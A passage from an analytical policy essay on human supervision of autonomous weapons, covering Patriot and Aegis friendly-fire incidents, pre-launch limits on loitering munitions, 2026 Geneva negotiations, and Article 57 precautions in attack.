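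A stop function also needs someone who will use it. On the night of the Gettysburg shooting, someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times reports that the ship fired both its missiles within about a minute, but that the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report. The War Zone adds that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), a summary by U.S. Fleet Forces Command, cites a "lack of forceful backup" on the cruiser, which suggests that others on board did not challenge the mistake strongly enough.

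After the Patriot battalion shot down the F/A-18, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not ended the engagement once the missile was in the air. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight. The system had identified the target as a ballistic missile, so he doubts that the launch crew knew they had engaged an aircraft, and supervisors have no reason to stop an engagement when they see no sign of an error.

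### The case for letting the machine fire

People can also die if a weapon has to wait for a person. In 2003, Patriot units engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success, and none of the missiles killed anyone in the coalition forces or did any damage. Hawley, who is quite pessimistic about supervision, still thinks a high level of automation is clearly necessary against a large salvo of ballistic missiles. Operators who checked each missile could be overwhelmed.

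Czechia made a similar argument in Geneva on 1 September 2026. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said that a system facing multiple incoming threats may need to carry out many engagements in a very short time. With 3 seconds per missile, requiring individual approval could let some missiles through. Those missiles would endanger the people on the ship or in the town below, some of whom might be civilians.

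The aftermath of the F/A-18 shooting shows that tighter control can leave a defensive weapon unable to do its job. The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for this to be practical, so the decision in effect put Patriot out of action. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles for Patriot to shoot at. If it had, people on the ground might have died because of a rule meant to protect aircrew.

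This is a good argument for using an automatic mode against missiles, but not for leaving it on. In both Patriot shootings, the system had misclassified an aircraft as a missile, so a rule allowing automatic fire only at missiles would have prevented neither. Patriot inherited its automatic mode from Safeguard, which was built to meet a nuclear attack at the edge of space, where there would be few friendly aircraft to hit, whereas there were thousands over Kuwait. The important human judgement is therefore often whether to switch to automatic at all, and the supervisor's most useful act may be to switch back when the salvo is over.

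US policy partly reflects this reasoning, since it exempts certain supervised defensive weapons from senior review. But a sailor with 3 seconds per missile can't check individual targets. She can realistically notice that the gun is firing when there is no attack, or that a friendly helicopter is approaching, and turn the whole system off.

### What design and training can change

Supervision seems most likely to catch an error when the supervisor has more than enough time to assess and stop an attack, and can see information that the weapon's software has not already interpreted. She also needs to expect occasional mistakes from the weapon and to know that no one will punish her for stopping an attack. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado perhaps had enough time, but had very little independent information. Without these conditions, a supervisor can be present and make almost no difference.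 Hawley says officials have been content to treat "a warm body at the system's control station" as meeting the requirement for human control.

Some remedies are design changes. A display can show the raw radar track and the reasons for a classification next to the classification, so that a supervisor can see, for example, that the system classified a track as a missile partly because it received no IFF reply. It can also show prominently when a link or sensor has failed, and what an order will do in the current mode. Hawley's main criticism of Patriot's automatic mode was that it was nearly all-or-nothing and gave operators few points at which to influence an engagement. The Defense Science Board also recommended safe return corridors for friendly aircraft, which would leave supervisors fewer ambiguous tracks to judge.

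Training has to cover cases in which the machine is wrong. Before 2003, Patriot crews mostly practised set routines, and the Army's board of inquiry criticised these "rote drills". Crews later began to train on incidents like those in Iraq and learned to question the system's classifications. According to The War Zone, the Navy has started 15 training initiatives since the Gettysburg shooting and has spent more than $55 million on faults in the Aegis system. Crews also need practice with the rest of the force. The Gettysburg had operated with its carrier group on only seven of the 45 days before the shooting.

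The effect of these changes is less clear. After the war, the Army tested new Patriot software and a new coordination centre, which was meant to give commanders a better picture than "two people inside a van" had. Hawley reports that friendly-fire incidents like those in Iraq were still far too frequent during the test. The unit's training had fallen short of its goals, so the test doesn't show what a well-prepared crew could have done with the new equipment. But ten years later, Hawley wrote that similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. He also noted that the Army had not substantially lengthened the training and that it moved operators to other jobs before they became really proficient.

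Armed forces could measure the value of supervision more directly than they usually seem to. They could insert false targets into exercises without warning, late in a long shift and with a degraded link, and count how often supervisors stopped the system from engaging them in time. They would also need to count how often supervisors stopped it from engaging real missiles, since a crew that vetoed every engagement would get a perfect score on the false targets.

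## Limits set before launch

People can also control a weapon that no one is watching by deciding in advance what it may attack, where, for how long and how often. They can test it first and program it to shut itself down. These limits keep working when the radio link fails or the supervisor loses concentration, but they reflect only what people knew when they set them. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023), the expert group concluded that states should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations.

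An anti-radar munition that searches an area, like the Harpy, depends on such limits more than most weapons do, because no one can recall it unless it has a data link. A hypothetical model that flies at 50 metres per second and carries fuel for two hours could reach any point within 360 kilometres of its launcher, an area of about 400,000 square kilometres, which is larger than Germany. In this example, an officer limits the search before launch to two types of radar in a box measuring 10 by 10 kilometres, and sets a time at which the search must end.

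### Target types and area

The list of radar types keeps the munition from attacking an airport's or a fishing boat's radar if their signals differ enough from those listed. It cannot be used to tell the two armies' radars apart if both use the same model, or to tell whether an enemy crew has surrendered and left its radar switched on. It also contains no information about what is next to the radar, such as a clinic.

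In its August 2026 paper, the ICRC proposed a stricter limit on target types that would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. This would exclude objects that are targets only because of their current use, intended use or location. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 had a similar measure that confined weapons to a defined perimeter and to "military objects", but the chair later removed it. Restoring it would not affect the anti-radar munition but would rule out the drone that searched for buses. A force could still attack a bus full of soldiers with a weapon that a person aims. The restriction works well to prevent strikes on objects that have returned to civilian use, but it does not protect civilians near a tank.

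The search box keeps the munition away from the town 30 kilometres down the road and reduces the number of objects that the software could mistake for a target. But people can still enter the box, and the munition stays inside it only if its navigation works. If jamming blocked the satellite signal and the munition's estimate of its position drifted by 2 kilometres an hour, the munition could be searching 4 kilometres outside the box by the end of its flight.

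Sometimes the safest choice is to change the time or place of an attack rather than restrict it. The United States made this point on 1 September 2026, according to the United Nations transcript, when it asked for wording that covered both. India also preferred "adjusting" to "restricting" because it considered "adjusting" more neutral. China found the references to scale, duration and geographical scope too limiting and wanted to keep only the reference to types of target.

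### How a judgement ages

A time limit restricts how much older the officer's information can get while the munition flies. A simple illustrative model, not based on data from any conflict, shows how quickly the delay can matter.

Suppose the officer knows at launch that there are no civilians in the box. Civilians then enter at random and independently of each other, on average one every five hours, or 0.2 an hour. The chance that no one has entered after *t* hours is e^(-0.2t), which is about 97% after ten minutes, 67% after two hours and 20% after eight hours.

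A larger or busier box has more arrivals, so the officer's judgement goes out of date sooner. The second row of the table is for a box with four times the area and four times as many arrivals. The third row is for the original box in a place ten times as busy. The last column shows how long the officer can remain at least 95% sure that no one has entered.

| Average arrivals per hour | No one after 10 minutes | No one after 2 hours | No one after 8 hours | Time until the chance falls to 95% |
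|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (original box) | 97% | 67% | 20% | 15 minutes |
| 0.8 (four times the area) | 88% | 20% | 0.2% | 4 minutes |
| 2 (ten times as busy) | 72% | 2% | Almost zero | 1.5 minutes |

The risk here depends only on the arrival rate multiplied by the time, so two hours in the larger box are as risky as eight hours in the original one. This is a reason not to fix a single time limit for every weapon. A two-hour limit might be very cautious in a desert but reckless at the edge of a town. The measures that governments discussed in 2026 set no maximum area or period, as the ICRC told the group on 1 September.

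Information about the area also goes out of date from the time someone last looked at it, which may be well before launch. If the officer relied on pictures that were three hours old at launch, the chance that the box was still empty was only 55% at launch and would be 37% two hours later. A time limit measured from launch doesn't count those first three hours. Reconnaissance just before launch can therefore reduce this risk more than a shorter flight.

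Some of the model's many omissions make it too pessimistic. Civilians leave the area as well as enter it, and most of those who enter will be nowhere near the strike. A warhead that is dangerous within 50 metres endangers less than 0.01 square kilometres, so a person at a random spot in a 100-square-kilometre box would have a less than 1 in 10,000 chance of being close enough to be harmed. The law also doesn't require an area to be empty of civilians, only that the expected harm to them is not excessive.

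The model's other omissions make it too optimistic. It places people at random, although roads and villages concentrate them and armies often put radars near roads. It treats arrivals as independent, although a hundred people may flee a neighbouring town together, perhaps because of the same offensive that the munition is supporting. It also assumes that the officer was right at launch and ignores changes to the target itself, such as a crew surrendering.

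Ireland's delegate told the expert group on 1 September that a determination made once before activation becomes "progressively less meaningful" as the weapon continues to operate, according to the United Nations transcript. Ireland therefore wanted people to remain able to act on their judgement throughout the operation. The United States said it appreciated the concern about long gaps between the judgement and the strike, but saw practical problems with measures to address it.

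### What testing adds

All these limits depend on the munition behaving as the officer expects. Testing can reveal, for example, that the software misidentifies a certain weather radar as a military one, so engineers can fix the error before anyone uses the weapon.

Tests are less effective at ruling out rare mistakes. If a munition completes 300 independent trials without an error, its makers can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 error-free trials. Even then, the result applies only to conditions like those in the tests. An enemy who modifies a radar's signal or sets up decoys may create conditions the engineers never tested, and no test can establish who will be near the target during an attack.

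Delegations argued about what kind of testing the text should describe. In its August paper, the ICRC called for tests in realistic and variable environments and treated them as essential to meaningful human control. According to United Nations transcripts, another delegation wanted to restore the word "realistic" to the text because realistic simulations inform the judgement people must make before using a weapon.

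Participants also disagreed about what testing should establish. On 3 September, according to the United Nations transcript, Nottingham University's representative distinguished reliability, the probability that a weapon functions correctly, from predictability, people's ability to anticipate how it will behave in foreseeable conditions. An officer who sets limits needs both. A munition that correctly attacks 99% of the listed radars is reliable, but the officer also needs to know what it will do if two radars are transmitting at once. The revised draft that day kept both terms but dropped "explainable", and Chile and Stop Killer Robots regretted the removal.

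### Self-deactivation

A munition that finds no radar before its time limit expires still carries a live warhead. It can destroy itself in the air, dive into a place chosen in advance, or disarm itself and land. Each option prevents it from attacking after the officer's judgement is out of date and reduces the danger that it will explode when someone finds it.

A timer can't prevent a mistaken attack in the first hour of a two-hour search. It can also fail. If a force launched 500 munitions, half of them found no target, and 2% of the self-destruct mechanisms failed, five live warheads would be left behind.

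Engineers can also program the munition to break off an attack under certain conditions, for instance if the radar switches off during the final dive. Finland told the group that onboard intelligence could abort an attack at any point in the authorised operation. That seems too optimistic, because a munition can only respond to what its sensors detect, and a seeker that picks up radar signals will not detect people walking past the antenna.

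One measure in the December 2025 draft called on states to ensure that someone could deactivate a weapon in a timely manner "and/or" that the weapon could destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Only the first option requires a person and a working link, so a munition with a timer and no link would have satisfied the measure.

By September the discussion was about a shorter phrase on timely deactivation or neutralisation. China preferred to address this at the design stage by incorporating deactivation and self-destruction capabilities "as needed", and noted that some small weapons deactivate automatically when they lose their connection. The United States objected to "in a timely manner" because IHL sets no abstract time limits on weapons. It suggested borrowing from the CCW's amended protocol on mines and booby traps, so that people would take feasible measures to neutralise or deactivate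 a weapon once it no longer served the military purpose for which they had activated it.

The US wording suits a munition left over after a battle. It is much less useful when judgements become outdated, because a munition that has been searching for the same radar for two days is still serving its original purpose.

### Capping the number of engagements

The December draft also listed "the number of engagements that LAWS can undertake autonomously" among the things people could limit. On 1 September the chair proposed deleting the phrase. He said there was no consensus on whether it was needed, since the text already mentioned the scale of the operation.

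The best argument for capping the number of strikes is that software tends to repeat its mistakes. Suppose a drone carries 20 small missiles, and a software fault makes it mistake grain lorries for rocket launchers. Without a cap, it could destroy 20 lorries before anyone looked at the results. With a cap of three, it would have to stop after the third until a person authorised it to continue. The cap wouldn't protect the first three lorries, and it doesn't limit how much harm each strike does.

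Ireland called the cap on the number of engagements one of the text's few concrete limits on how long a weapon could operate autonomously. Egypt called it one of the few quantifiable and verifiable safeguards, and warned that without it the remaining measures would be "easier to satisfy in form without substance". Stop Killer Robots said that a system capable of unlimited engagements seemed neither lawful nor acceptable. Portugal, Nigeria and the ICRC also wanted to keep the cap, as did Human Rights Watch in its statement to the session, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Norway accepted that "scale" already covered the number of engagements, but thought that a limit before "some kind of reauthorization" would give commanders practical guidance.

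Several states opposed a cap on the number of engagements. Czechia, citing defence against many incoming threats, said that the number alone did not meaningfully indicate whether a weapon's use complied with IHL. Spain agreed with Czechia's reasons. Türkiye said that fixing a number in advance was not practicable for coordinated operations with several platforms. Italy thought that a cap would be an ineffective control and could lead to a proliferation of systems. Germany, Denmark and South Korea also accepted the deletion.

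The anti-radar munition illustrates Italy's point. It destroys itself when it strikes, so it is already capped at one strike. A force that wants 50 strikes launches 50 munitions, and if they share a faulty list of radar types, they can all make the same mistake. A cap on each weapon would therefore achieve little without a limit on how many weapons people release together, which is part of what "scale" means.

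Czechia's argument is strong for a ship's gun facing a salvo of missiles, where stopping after a fixed number of shots could get the crew killed. But the draft would have let a commander choose the number, setting a high limit for the gun and a low one for a drone that hunts vehicles on public roads. Mentioning the cap as one option among several therefore seems better than requiring it every time.

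The number of engagements did not come up again at the last formal meeting before the group adopted its report. The United Nations transcript of that meeting, which records the chair's understandings and a long statement by Türkiye, does not establish whether the final report includes the cap on engagements.

### Weapons that change their own limits

The limits in the officer's plan work only if the munition stays within them. If the software could extend the search box after an hour without a match, or add a new radar type to its target list, it could override her decisions even with every component working properly.

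Under the December draft, states were to ensure that a weapon could not significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". By September, the wording covered both target and mission parameters, and a human had to make or authorise any substantial change. The chair also proposed removing a phrase that had limited this to weapons "active in an operational context", because he considered changes without human approval undesirable at any time.

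Türkiye wanted the phrase restored so that weapons could keep some autonomy under jamming. Its delegate argued that the deletion would extend the authorisation requirement to a weapon's whole life cycle. She suggested instead that a human could authorise either the modification or the later use of the modified system. That would work for a munition whose software changes in storage, because an officer could inspect the new version before launch, but it would help much less if the software changed in flight, when there might be no later use to authorise.

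Israel wanted to remove the reference to a human from the clause and prohibit only modifications that would violate IHL. It argued that lawful updates could happen within predefined legal and technical constraints without real-time human involvement. China feared that the clause might require constant human control and rule out reliable authorisation in advance. The United States found the clause problematic practically and legally.

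Others thought the clause was too weak. New Zealand preferred "materially" to "substantially", because a small change can have a large effect. Moving one edge of the search box by 500 metres, for example, matters if it would bring a village inside. India asked what made a modification substantial. Belgium noted that "a human" could be anyone, including an employee of the manufacturer, and wanted the text to specify a human operating the system.

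Much of this disagreement comes from confusing adaptation within the officer's limits with changes to those limits. A munition that switches to a camera for navigation when it loses its satellite signal, or flies around a storm without leaving the box, is adapting within the limits, while one that searches outside the box is changing them. The officer can authorise adaptation before launch by listing what the munition may do when it is jammed. This would meet most of Türkiye's military concern, and also China's concern about advance authorisation, without letting the munition choose a new area or type of target.

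Hours before the group adopted its report, Türkiye put on record its understanding that paragraph 36(d) of the final text still allows a weapon to act autonomously, for instance to protect itself or to navigate, within "mission parameters previously authorized by a human being". This is Türkiye's interpretation, not the paragraph's wording, and other delegations may read the paragraph more strictly.

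Even a strict reading protects people only as far as the original limits do. If an officer authorises a search for any military vehicle within 300 kilometres, the munition can select any such vehicle in that area without modifying those limits.

### Duties or examples

The argument over each measure was partly about what listing it would mean. The December draft said that states "should ensure" human judgement and control "through, inter alia, the following measures". "Should" made this a recommendation, and "inter alia" ("among other things") left room for unlisted measures. The wording left unclear whether a state that followed the recommendation had to take all the listed measures or could choose among them.

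In September the chair deliberately avoided words like "must" and "should", writing only that the measures "include inter alia" those on the list. Norway called this "quite clever" because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. Egypt objected that the paragraph named no one who had to act and contained no verb of obligation, which left states free to treat the measures as aspirations.

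Ireland, Belgium and the ICRC wanted a mandatory list. The ICRC told the group that the measures were a minimum and "all required", even if the details varied from case to case. It added that two of them, on limiting effects and on deactivation, already contained the word "can". These two measures required people to be able to impose limits or shut a weapon down, but not always to do so.

Czechia, South Korea, Canada and Finland regarded the list as examples. Australia said it could not support wording that required the measures in all circumstances. India thought that a state might take only one or two of them, and suggested returning to the 2023 report's wording, under which states should act "where necessary". Israel proposed saying that measures "can include, where appropriate" those on the list.

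The United States took a position between these. It preferred a longer list of options, but named three measures it considered always necessary under the rules on attacks: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the anticipated effects, and measures that limit harm to civilians. People would always have to carry these out, though feasibility would affect how thoroughly. The US wanted stronger language on the third measure than the chair had proposed. Its delegate said that "can" was too weak because people must limit a weapon's effects as the rules require, not merely be able to.

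A revised draft on 3 September added "as feasible" to the neighbouring paragraph, which covers the factors people should consider. Sri Lanka objected that this could turn a legal duty into an operational preference. Stop Killer Robots feared that states could now read the measures as optional.

The evidence suggests that the adopted text treats the measures as something weaker than duties. According to the United Nations transcript, when the chair presented the report to the Review Conference's preparatory committee, he described control and human judgement as a "requirement" but called the measures only "relevant". Before the adoption, Türkiye named six paragraphs whose "must" it took to reflect existing obligations. The paragraph with the measures was not among them, although Türkiye did not present its list as complete. Even a "must" in the report would not have created a new legal obligation,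 because the group was drafting elements for a possible instrument.

Whether the list sets out duties or only examples may matter little for the anti-radar munition, because its fuel limits how long it can operate even if the officer sets no limit. It matters much more for a weapon that can lie dormant on the seabed for a year and attack the first ship that fits its profile. If the list sets out duties, the people who deploy that weapon must at least be able to limit how long it stays active. Otherwise, they could argue that a narrow target profile and a remote location are enough, and set no time limit.

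## Whether the laws of war require supervision during an attack

The measures in the Geneva text are not yet binding, so the existing laws of war still govern the use of autonomous weapons. The most relevant rules are in Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I, on precautions in attack. Quéguiner, who surveyed these precautions for the *International Review of the Red Cross*, treats the article as their primary source. Article 57 doesn't mention autonomous weapons or supervision, so whether someone must watch a weapon during an attack depends on what each clause requires and on what counts as one attack.

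### What Article 57 asks of people

The first paragraph of Article 57 says that in military operations "constant care shall be taken to spare the civilian population". It doesn't say who must take this care, and it applies for as long as the operation lasts. Military operations include more than attacks. In *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, Jensen (2020) quotes a standard commentary that includes any movement or manoeuvre "with a view to combat", so the duty already applies while a drone is only searching. He also cites the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert study of the law on cyber operations, which takes "constant" to mean that people need situational awareness throughout an operation, not only while preparing it. This is probably the closest Article 57 comes to a duty to watch. But a headquarters can follow events in an area through patrols, aircraft and radio reports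 without assigning anyone to a particular weapon.

The second paragraph covers attacks and places its first duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". At the conference that drafted the protocol, Switzerland complained that this wording could burden junior soldiers with decisions that belonged to their superiors. But according to the commentary, most delegations wanted a single rule that would also cover close combat, where junior officers may have to make serious decisions about civilians. Some states declared that certain precautions apply only at or above a particular level of command. IIHL (2021), a talk at the International Institute of Humanitarian Law in Sanremo, rejects that reading and assigns the duties to whoever has the authority and practical ability to take a precaution.

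On that view, a supervisor who can stop a strike has legal duties of her own, whatever her rank. If her force buys weapons without a stop function, no one can stop the strike, so no one has those duties. It would be strange if a force could avoid a legal duty this way, which is one reason the choice of weapon matters so much.

Planners and commanders must do everything feasible to verify that the objectives "to be attacked" are military. When an officer releases a weapon that finds its own targets, no one yet knows which objects it will attack. The officer can verify that the target profile describes something military and that little else in the area would fit it. Sari's detailed study of this duty describes target selection as narrowing the candidates over many stages, which suggests that people could also verify targets over several stages. But only someone with a current picture of the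 particular object could verify it just before the strike, and the duty requires this final check only where it is feasible.

Commanders must also take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics to avoid, or at least minimise, civilian harm. The ICRC argues that this duty can require them to choose an autonomous weapon that allows rapid intervention over one that doesn't, or to use a non-autonomous weapon instead. They make this choice before the attack, but it determines whether anyone can supervise the attack once it begins.

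Under the proportionality clause, planners and commanders must "refrain from deciding to launch" an attack that may be expected to cause excessive civilian harm. This wording applies to the decision to launch, so proportionality depends on what they could reasonably expect at that point. The clause doesn't require them to judge proportionality again when the weapon finds a target.

The next clause comes closer to requiring supervision during an attack. It says an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" if it becomes apparent that the objective is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. This duty applies after someone has decided to attack, so a judgement before launch can't fully satisfy it. But the clause doesn't say to whom this must become apparent. A supervisor watching a screen could see that a bus is full of civilians, but if no one is watching, that may not become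 apparent to anyone, and on a literal reading the duty never arises.

Two further duties affect autonomous weapons less often. Attackers must give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. If several objectives offer a similar military advantage, attackers must choose the one whose attack is likely to endanger civilians least. Software that always picks the nearest match could choose a radar beside a clinic over an equally useful one in an empty field. Jensen concludes that an autonomous weapon would have to be able to make this choice correctly. A supervisor with enough time could also make it for the weapon.

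### One attack or eight

All but the first of these duties apply to "attacks", which Article 49 defines as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". This definition is clear enough for a rifle shot, but it doesn't settle whether a drone that fires eight missiles in six hours carries out one attack or eight, or whether an attack begins when a person activates the drone or when the drone finds a target.

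According to the Asser Institute's *Balancing military and humanitarian interests*, the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik arranges the possible definitions of a single attack on a spectrum. One attack could be a single shot, all shots at the same target, a burst at a small group, or all shots at targets that share some characteristic. In his example, a commander has launched 13 attacks if each shot counts separately, but eight if all shots at the same target count as one attack.

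Whether the flight counts as one attack or several can change whether a strike is lawful. Suppose the drone with eight missiles is searching for radars, and its commander expects it to find seven in open country and one beside a clinic, where a strike might kill ten civilians. If the whole flight is one attack, she weighs ten deaths against the loss of the enemy's air defences and may decide that the harm isn't excessive. If each strike is a separate attack, she has to weigh ten deaths against the destruction of one radar, which may add little military advantage once the other seven are gone.

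Many states lean towards the broader view, at least for military advantage. The ICRC lists ten, including Australia, France, Germany and the United Kingdom, that want commanders to assess the advantage of an attack as a whole, not only of its isolated parts. The US military's law of war manual says much the same. The campaign group Article 36 (2015) accepts that one attack can include several uses of force, but argues that an attack must be limited in time and space and that people must apply the rules to each attack separately. It warns that increasing autonomy could broaden the idea of an attack until human control over each one means very little.

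The ICRC treats each selection and engagement of a specific person or object as a separate attack, but it considers all these attacks to begin when a person activates the weapon. It reasons that people must make the legal assessments and that, with an autonomous weapon, they can do so only before activation. It also points to the CCW's amended protocol on mines, under which several rules that usually govern attacks apply when someone lays the mine.

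The commander may still consider strikes together if they belong to one concerted operation with defined limits. She could count what destroying the radar beside the clinic contributes to the collapse of the air-defence network, but she would have to assess that strike separately, not only as part of the total.

| What counts as one attack | When must someone judge proportionality? | How long does the duty to cancel last? |
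|---|---|---|
| Each engagement, starting when the weapon finds a target | Just before each strike | Usually seconds |
| Each engagement, starting at activation (ICRC) | Before activation, for every strike that might follow | From activation until each strike |
| The whole deployment | Once, before launch | Until the last strike or until the weapon shuts down |

If a whole deployment counted as one attack, a commander who wanted to launch a weapon and leave it alone could make a single judgement covering every strike. But the attack would still be in progress between strikes, so the duty to cancel it would continue. If the first of eight missiles hit a school bus, for example, that duty would still apply to the other seven. According to the United Nations transcript, the United States told the expert group in September 2026 that any use of these weapons is necessarily an attack, but it did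 not say how many attacks one use can contain.

### The argument that someone must be watching

Human Rights Watch told the May 2025 consultation that human control should happen "at the time of attack, not long before". It gave the example of proportionality, which requires the person using the weapon to determine whether the civilian harm in a specific attack would be excessive, in surroundings that may be complex and change quickly.

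The military advantage of an attack can change, as can the civilian harm. Destroying a bridge may be very valuable while an enemy column is about to cross it and almost worthless the next morning. Only "concrete and direct" advantage counts under the law, so a commander can't rely on the bridge becoming important again. A judgement made the day before could therefore be wrong about both the advantage and the harm she has to weigh against it.

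The duty to cancel supports this argument because it is based on the possibility that people will learn something after they have decided to attack. The ICRC concludes from it that advance instructions alone are not enough. It also says people must keep their information up to date until launch and, where feasible, during the attack. Varella reports that Austria cited Article 57(2) and Rule 19, the customary version of the duty to cancel, when it argued that requiring human control would not be far from existing law.

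If a force tried to escape the duty by ensuring that no one learned anything, this would be hard to reconcile with constant care, or with the duty to choose weapons that minimise civilian harm. If an army has two otherwise equal drones and only one sends back pictures, it seems difficult to justify choosing the other for a road that civilians use.

Some advocates call for more than the law requires. ICRAC, a group of academics who work on robot weapons, proposes in its *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* that a commander have full awareness of the target area when initiating a specific attack. Few artillery officers have ever had full awareness of the area they were shelling, and Article 57 requires only what is feasible.

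Human Rights Watch's argument relies on the phrase "the time of attack", whose meaning depends on when an attack begins. If it begins at activation, an officer who assesses proportionality at activation has done so at the time of attack. The treaty's reference to "deciding to launch" supports the same reading. The argument therefore better supports limiting how long a weapon may operate after the judgement than requiring someone to watch it at all times. An officer can form a real expectation about a strike in the next ten minutes, but hardly about one next week. Human Rights Watch agrees that absolute human control is not required.

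### The argument that judgement before launch can be enough

Jensen argues that Article 57 requires an analysis but does not specify that a human must perform it. He expects that weapons may one day do this analysis as well as people, or better. He thinks the legal standard should be the best possible application of the rules, whether by a person or a machine. He relies partly on the scholar Masahiro Kurosaki, who thinks the usual test for proportionality, what a reasonable military commander would decide, could be adapted to machines.

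A more modest argument rests on the history of weapons. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, whom Jensen quotes, observe that attackers have lacked a perfect view of the target since at least the invention of the catapult, and that no one can call back a rock after throwing it. Article 57 didn't outlaw artillery, but most shells and bombs would violate it if the duty to cancel meant that every attack had to remain stoppable until impact.

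Merel Ekelhof makes a similar point about people with the example of a fighter pilot. A targeting cell that includes a lawyer has reviewed the target, but bad weather keeps the pilot from seeing it properly. He relies on the briefing, on the aircraft's computer to suggest when to release the bomb, and on the bomb's guidance system to steer it to the target. He never gathers intelligence or does a legal analysis himself. The person closest to the strike may therefore contribute less to its lawfulness than people who finished their work hours earlier.

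These comparisons have limits. The bomb goes to a target that the cell examined, usually within a minute or so of release, whereas an autonomous weapon may hit an object that no one has ever examined, several hours after anyone last considered the area. Ekelhof's pilot shows that a lawful attack doesn't need a person watching at the end, provided that people have checked the particular target beforehand, which they haven't done with an area-searching weapon.

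Jensen also accepts more than his conclusion suggests, writing that all autonomous weapons must be able to cancel or suspend an attack based on evidence they collect or receive from outside. A munition with no data link would meet this test only if its own sensors could detect a reason to stop. A seeker that detects only radar signals would probably fail this test.

Governments have mostly not followed him in letting machines make the legal judgement. In 2019 the expert group agreed that human judgement is essential for using these weapons lawfully, as the ICRC recalls. The United States told the group in September 2026 that the rules on attacks require people to make certain judgements in good faith, according to the United Nations transcript. It denied only that they must specifically find that each use is lawful, which it said is not always practically possible. Czechia said that software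 may classify objects but that people must make the legal assessment, though not necessarily immediately before each engagement.

Varella reports that Germany, Australia and France told the May 2025 consultation that direct control is not always necessary to comply with the law. Germany expected people to exercise control mostly before the weapon selects and engages a target. Australia said control at the moment of selection and engagement would not necessarily be required. France put more weight on the limits people set beforehand, but added that an operator must be able to monitor the system's reliability while it is deployed, which is a form of supervision even if it doesn't involve approving or vetoing each strike.

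### States outside the protocol and customary law

Some major military powers have never joined Additional Protocol I. Pocar, writing in about 2001, named nine states that had not ratified it. Japan and Iraq have since joined, but India, Indonesia, Iran, Israel, Pakistan, Türkiye and the United States have not.

Customary law still binds these states and imposes many of the same obligations. Even Jensen, who sees no requirement of human judgement, treats Article 57(2) as a statement of current customary law. The ICRC's *Precautions in attack* matches the article to Rules 15 to 21 of its study of customary law. The wording differs slightly. The treaty requires that an attack be cancelled, while the customary rule requires a party to do everything feasible to cancel it. This difference may matter little in practice, since even a party to the treaty can't recall a shell after firing it.

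Custom could also contain a separate rule that humans must control or supervise autonomous weapons. A customary rule needs consistent practice by states and a belief among them that the law requires it, which lawyers call *opinio juris*. The ICRC says that human operators supervise almost all current autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene, which is some evidence of practice. But armies have reasons other than legal obligation to supervise these weapons, such as protecting their own aircraft.

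Evidence that states believe the law requires human control is much harder to find. Türkiye told the expert group that practice is still forming and that human control over the use of force has not become a customary rule, although it supports such control as policy. The United States agreed that human control and judgement are not required by customary law, according to the United Nations transcript. It had also said at the 2025 consultation that no treaty contains such a rule. Australia took the same view there but supported human control as a way to comply with the law, as Varella reports. The United Kingdom acknowledged that the law does not expressly require human control but called it essential for compliance.

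These statements make it very difficult to argue that a separate customary rule exists today. But the customary duties to verify targets and cancel unlawful attacks still apply, and in some circumstances having someone watch the weapon may be the only feasible way to meet them.

### The Red Cross's position

The ICRC's position is between those of these two camps. The chair's draft proposed a standard of "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to Varella, the ICRC said at the 2025 consultation that this standard would require people to keep control over the weapon's effects, but not to have direct physical control of the weapon at all times.

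The ICRC's legal paper interprets existing law as requiring the user, before activating a weapon, to ensure that any strike it might carry out will be lawful, whatever triggers the strike and wherever and whenever it happens while the weapon is active. The user must also account for reasonably foreseeable changes. The ICRC thinks this is possible only if people strictly limit the weapon, and that it is easiest when the target's legal status is likely to stay the same until the strike. For example, a tank will usually still be a military objective an hour later, while a soldier can surrender within seconds.

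Tight limits can therefore partly replace supervision, though the ICRC does not treat them as a full substitute. It says that designers should enable the user to monitor a weapon and deactivate it in time. A weapon that doesn't allow this needs a way to destroy or neutralise itself, and a backup that deactivates it once it no longer serves its original purpose. Even so, such a mechanism doesn't prove that the user took all feasible precautions. If another available weapon would have allowed a precaution, the user can't excuse its absence by saying that the autonomous weapon made it impossible.

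The requirement to "ensure" that every possible strike is lawful seems too strong if "ensure" means "guarantee". The treaty's standard is based on feasible precautions and expected harm, and no commander can guarantee what an ordinary shell will do either. The reference to reasonably foreseeable changes brings the requirement closer to that standard, but a strike can still turn out badly even when the user has complied with the law.

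The ICRC also wants a new treaty to require effective human supervision and timely intervention. It acknowledges that states disagree about which limits follow from existing law, and it expects a treaty to give them a common understanding. This suggests that existing law is too unclear about supervision to leave the question to interpretation, though the ICRC does not concede that the law never requires it.

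### A weapon that outlives its commander's judgement

A weapon lying on land for a year would test these arguments better than one lying on the seabed, because Article 49 limits the protocol's rules on attacks mainly to warfare that may affect civilians on land.

Suppose a commander sends a drone to land on a hilltop above a mountain road and wait up to five days for an enemy armoured troop carrier to pass. Before activating it, she confirms that the road is closed to civilians and that an enemy column should arrive within a day. The column never comes. On the third day, the two sides agree to let civilians leave along the road. On the fourth, a single troop carrier drives past among 40 civilian cars, and the drone takes off.

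The carrier is probably still a lawful target, since the ICRC counts such vehicles as military by nature, but the attack may no longer be proportionate. At launch, the commander expected to damage a column and harm no civilians, but now the drone will destroy one vehicle and may kill several families.

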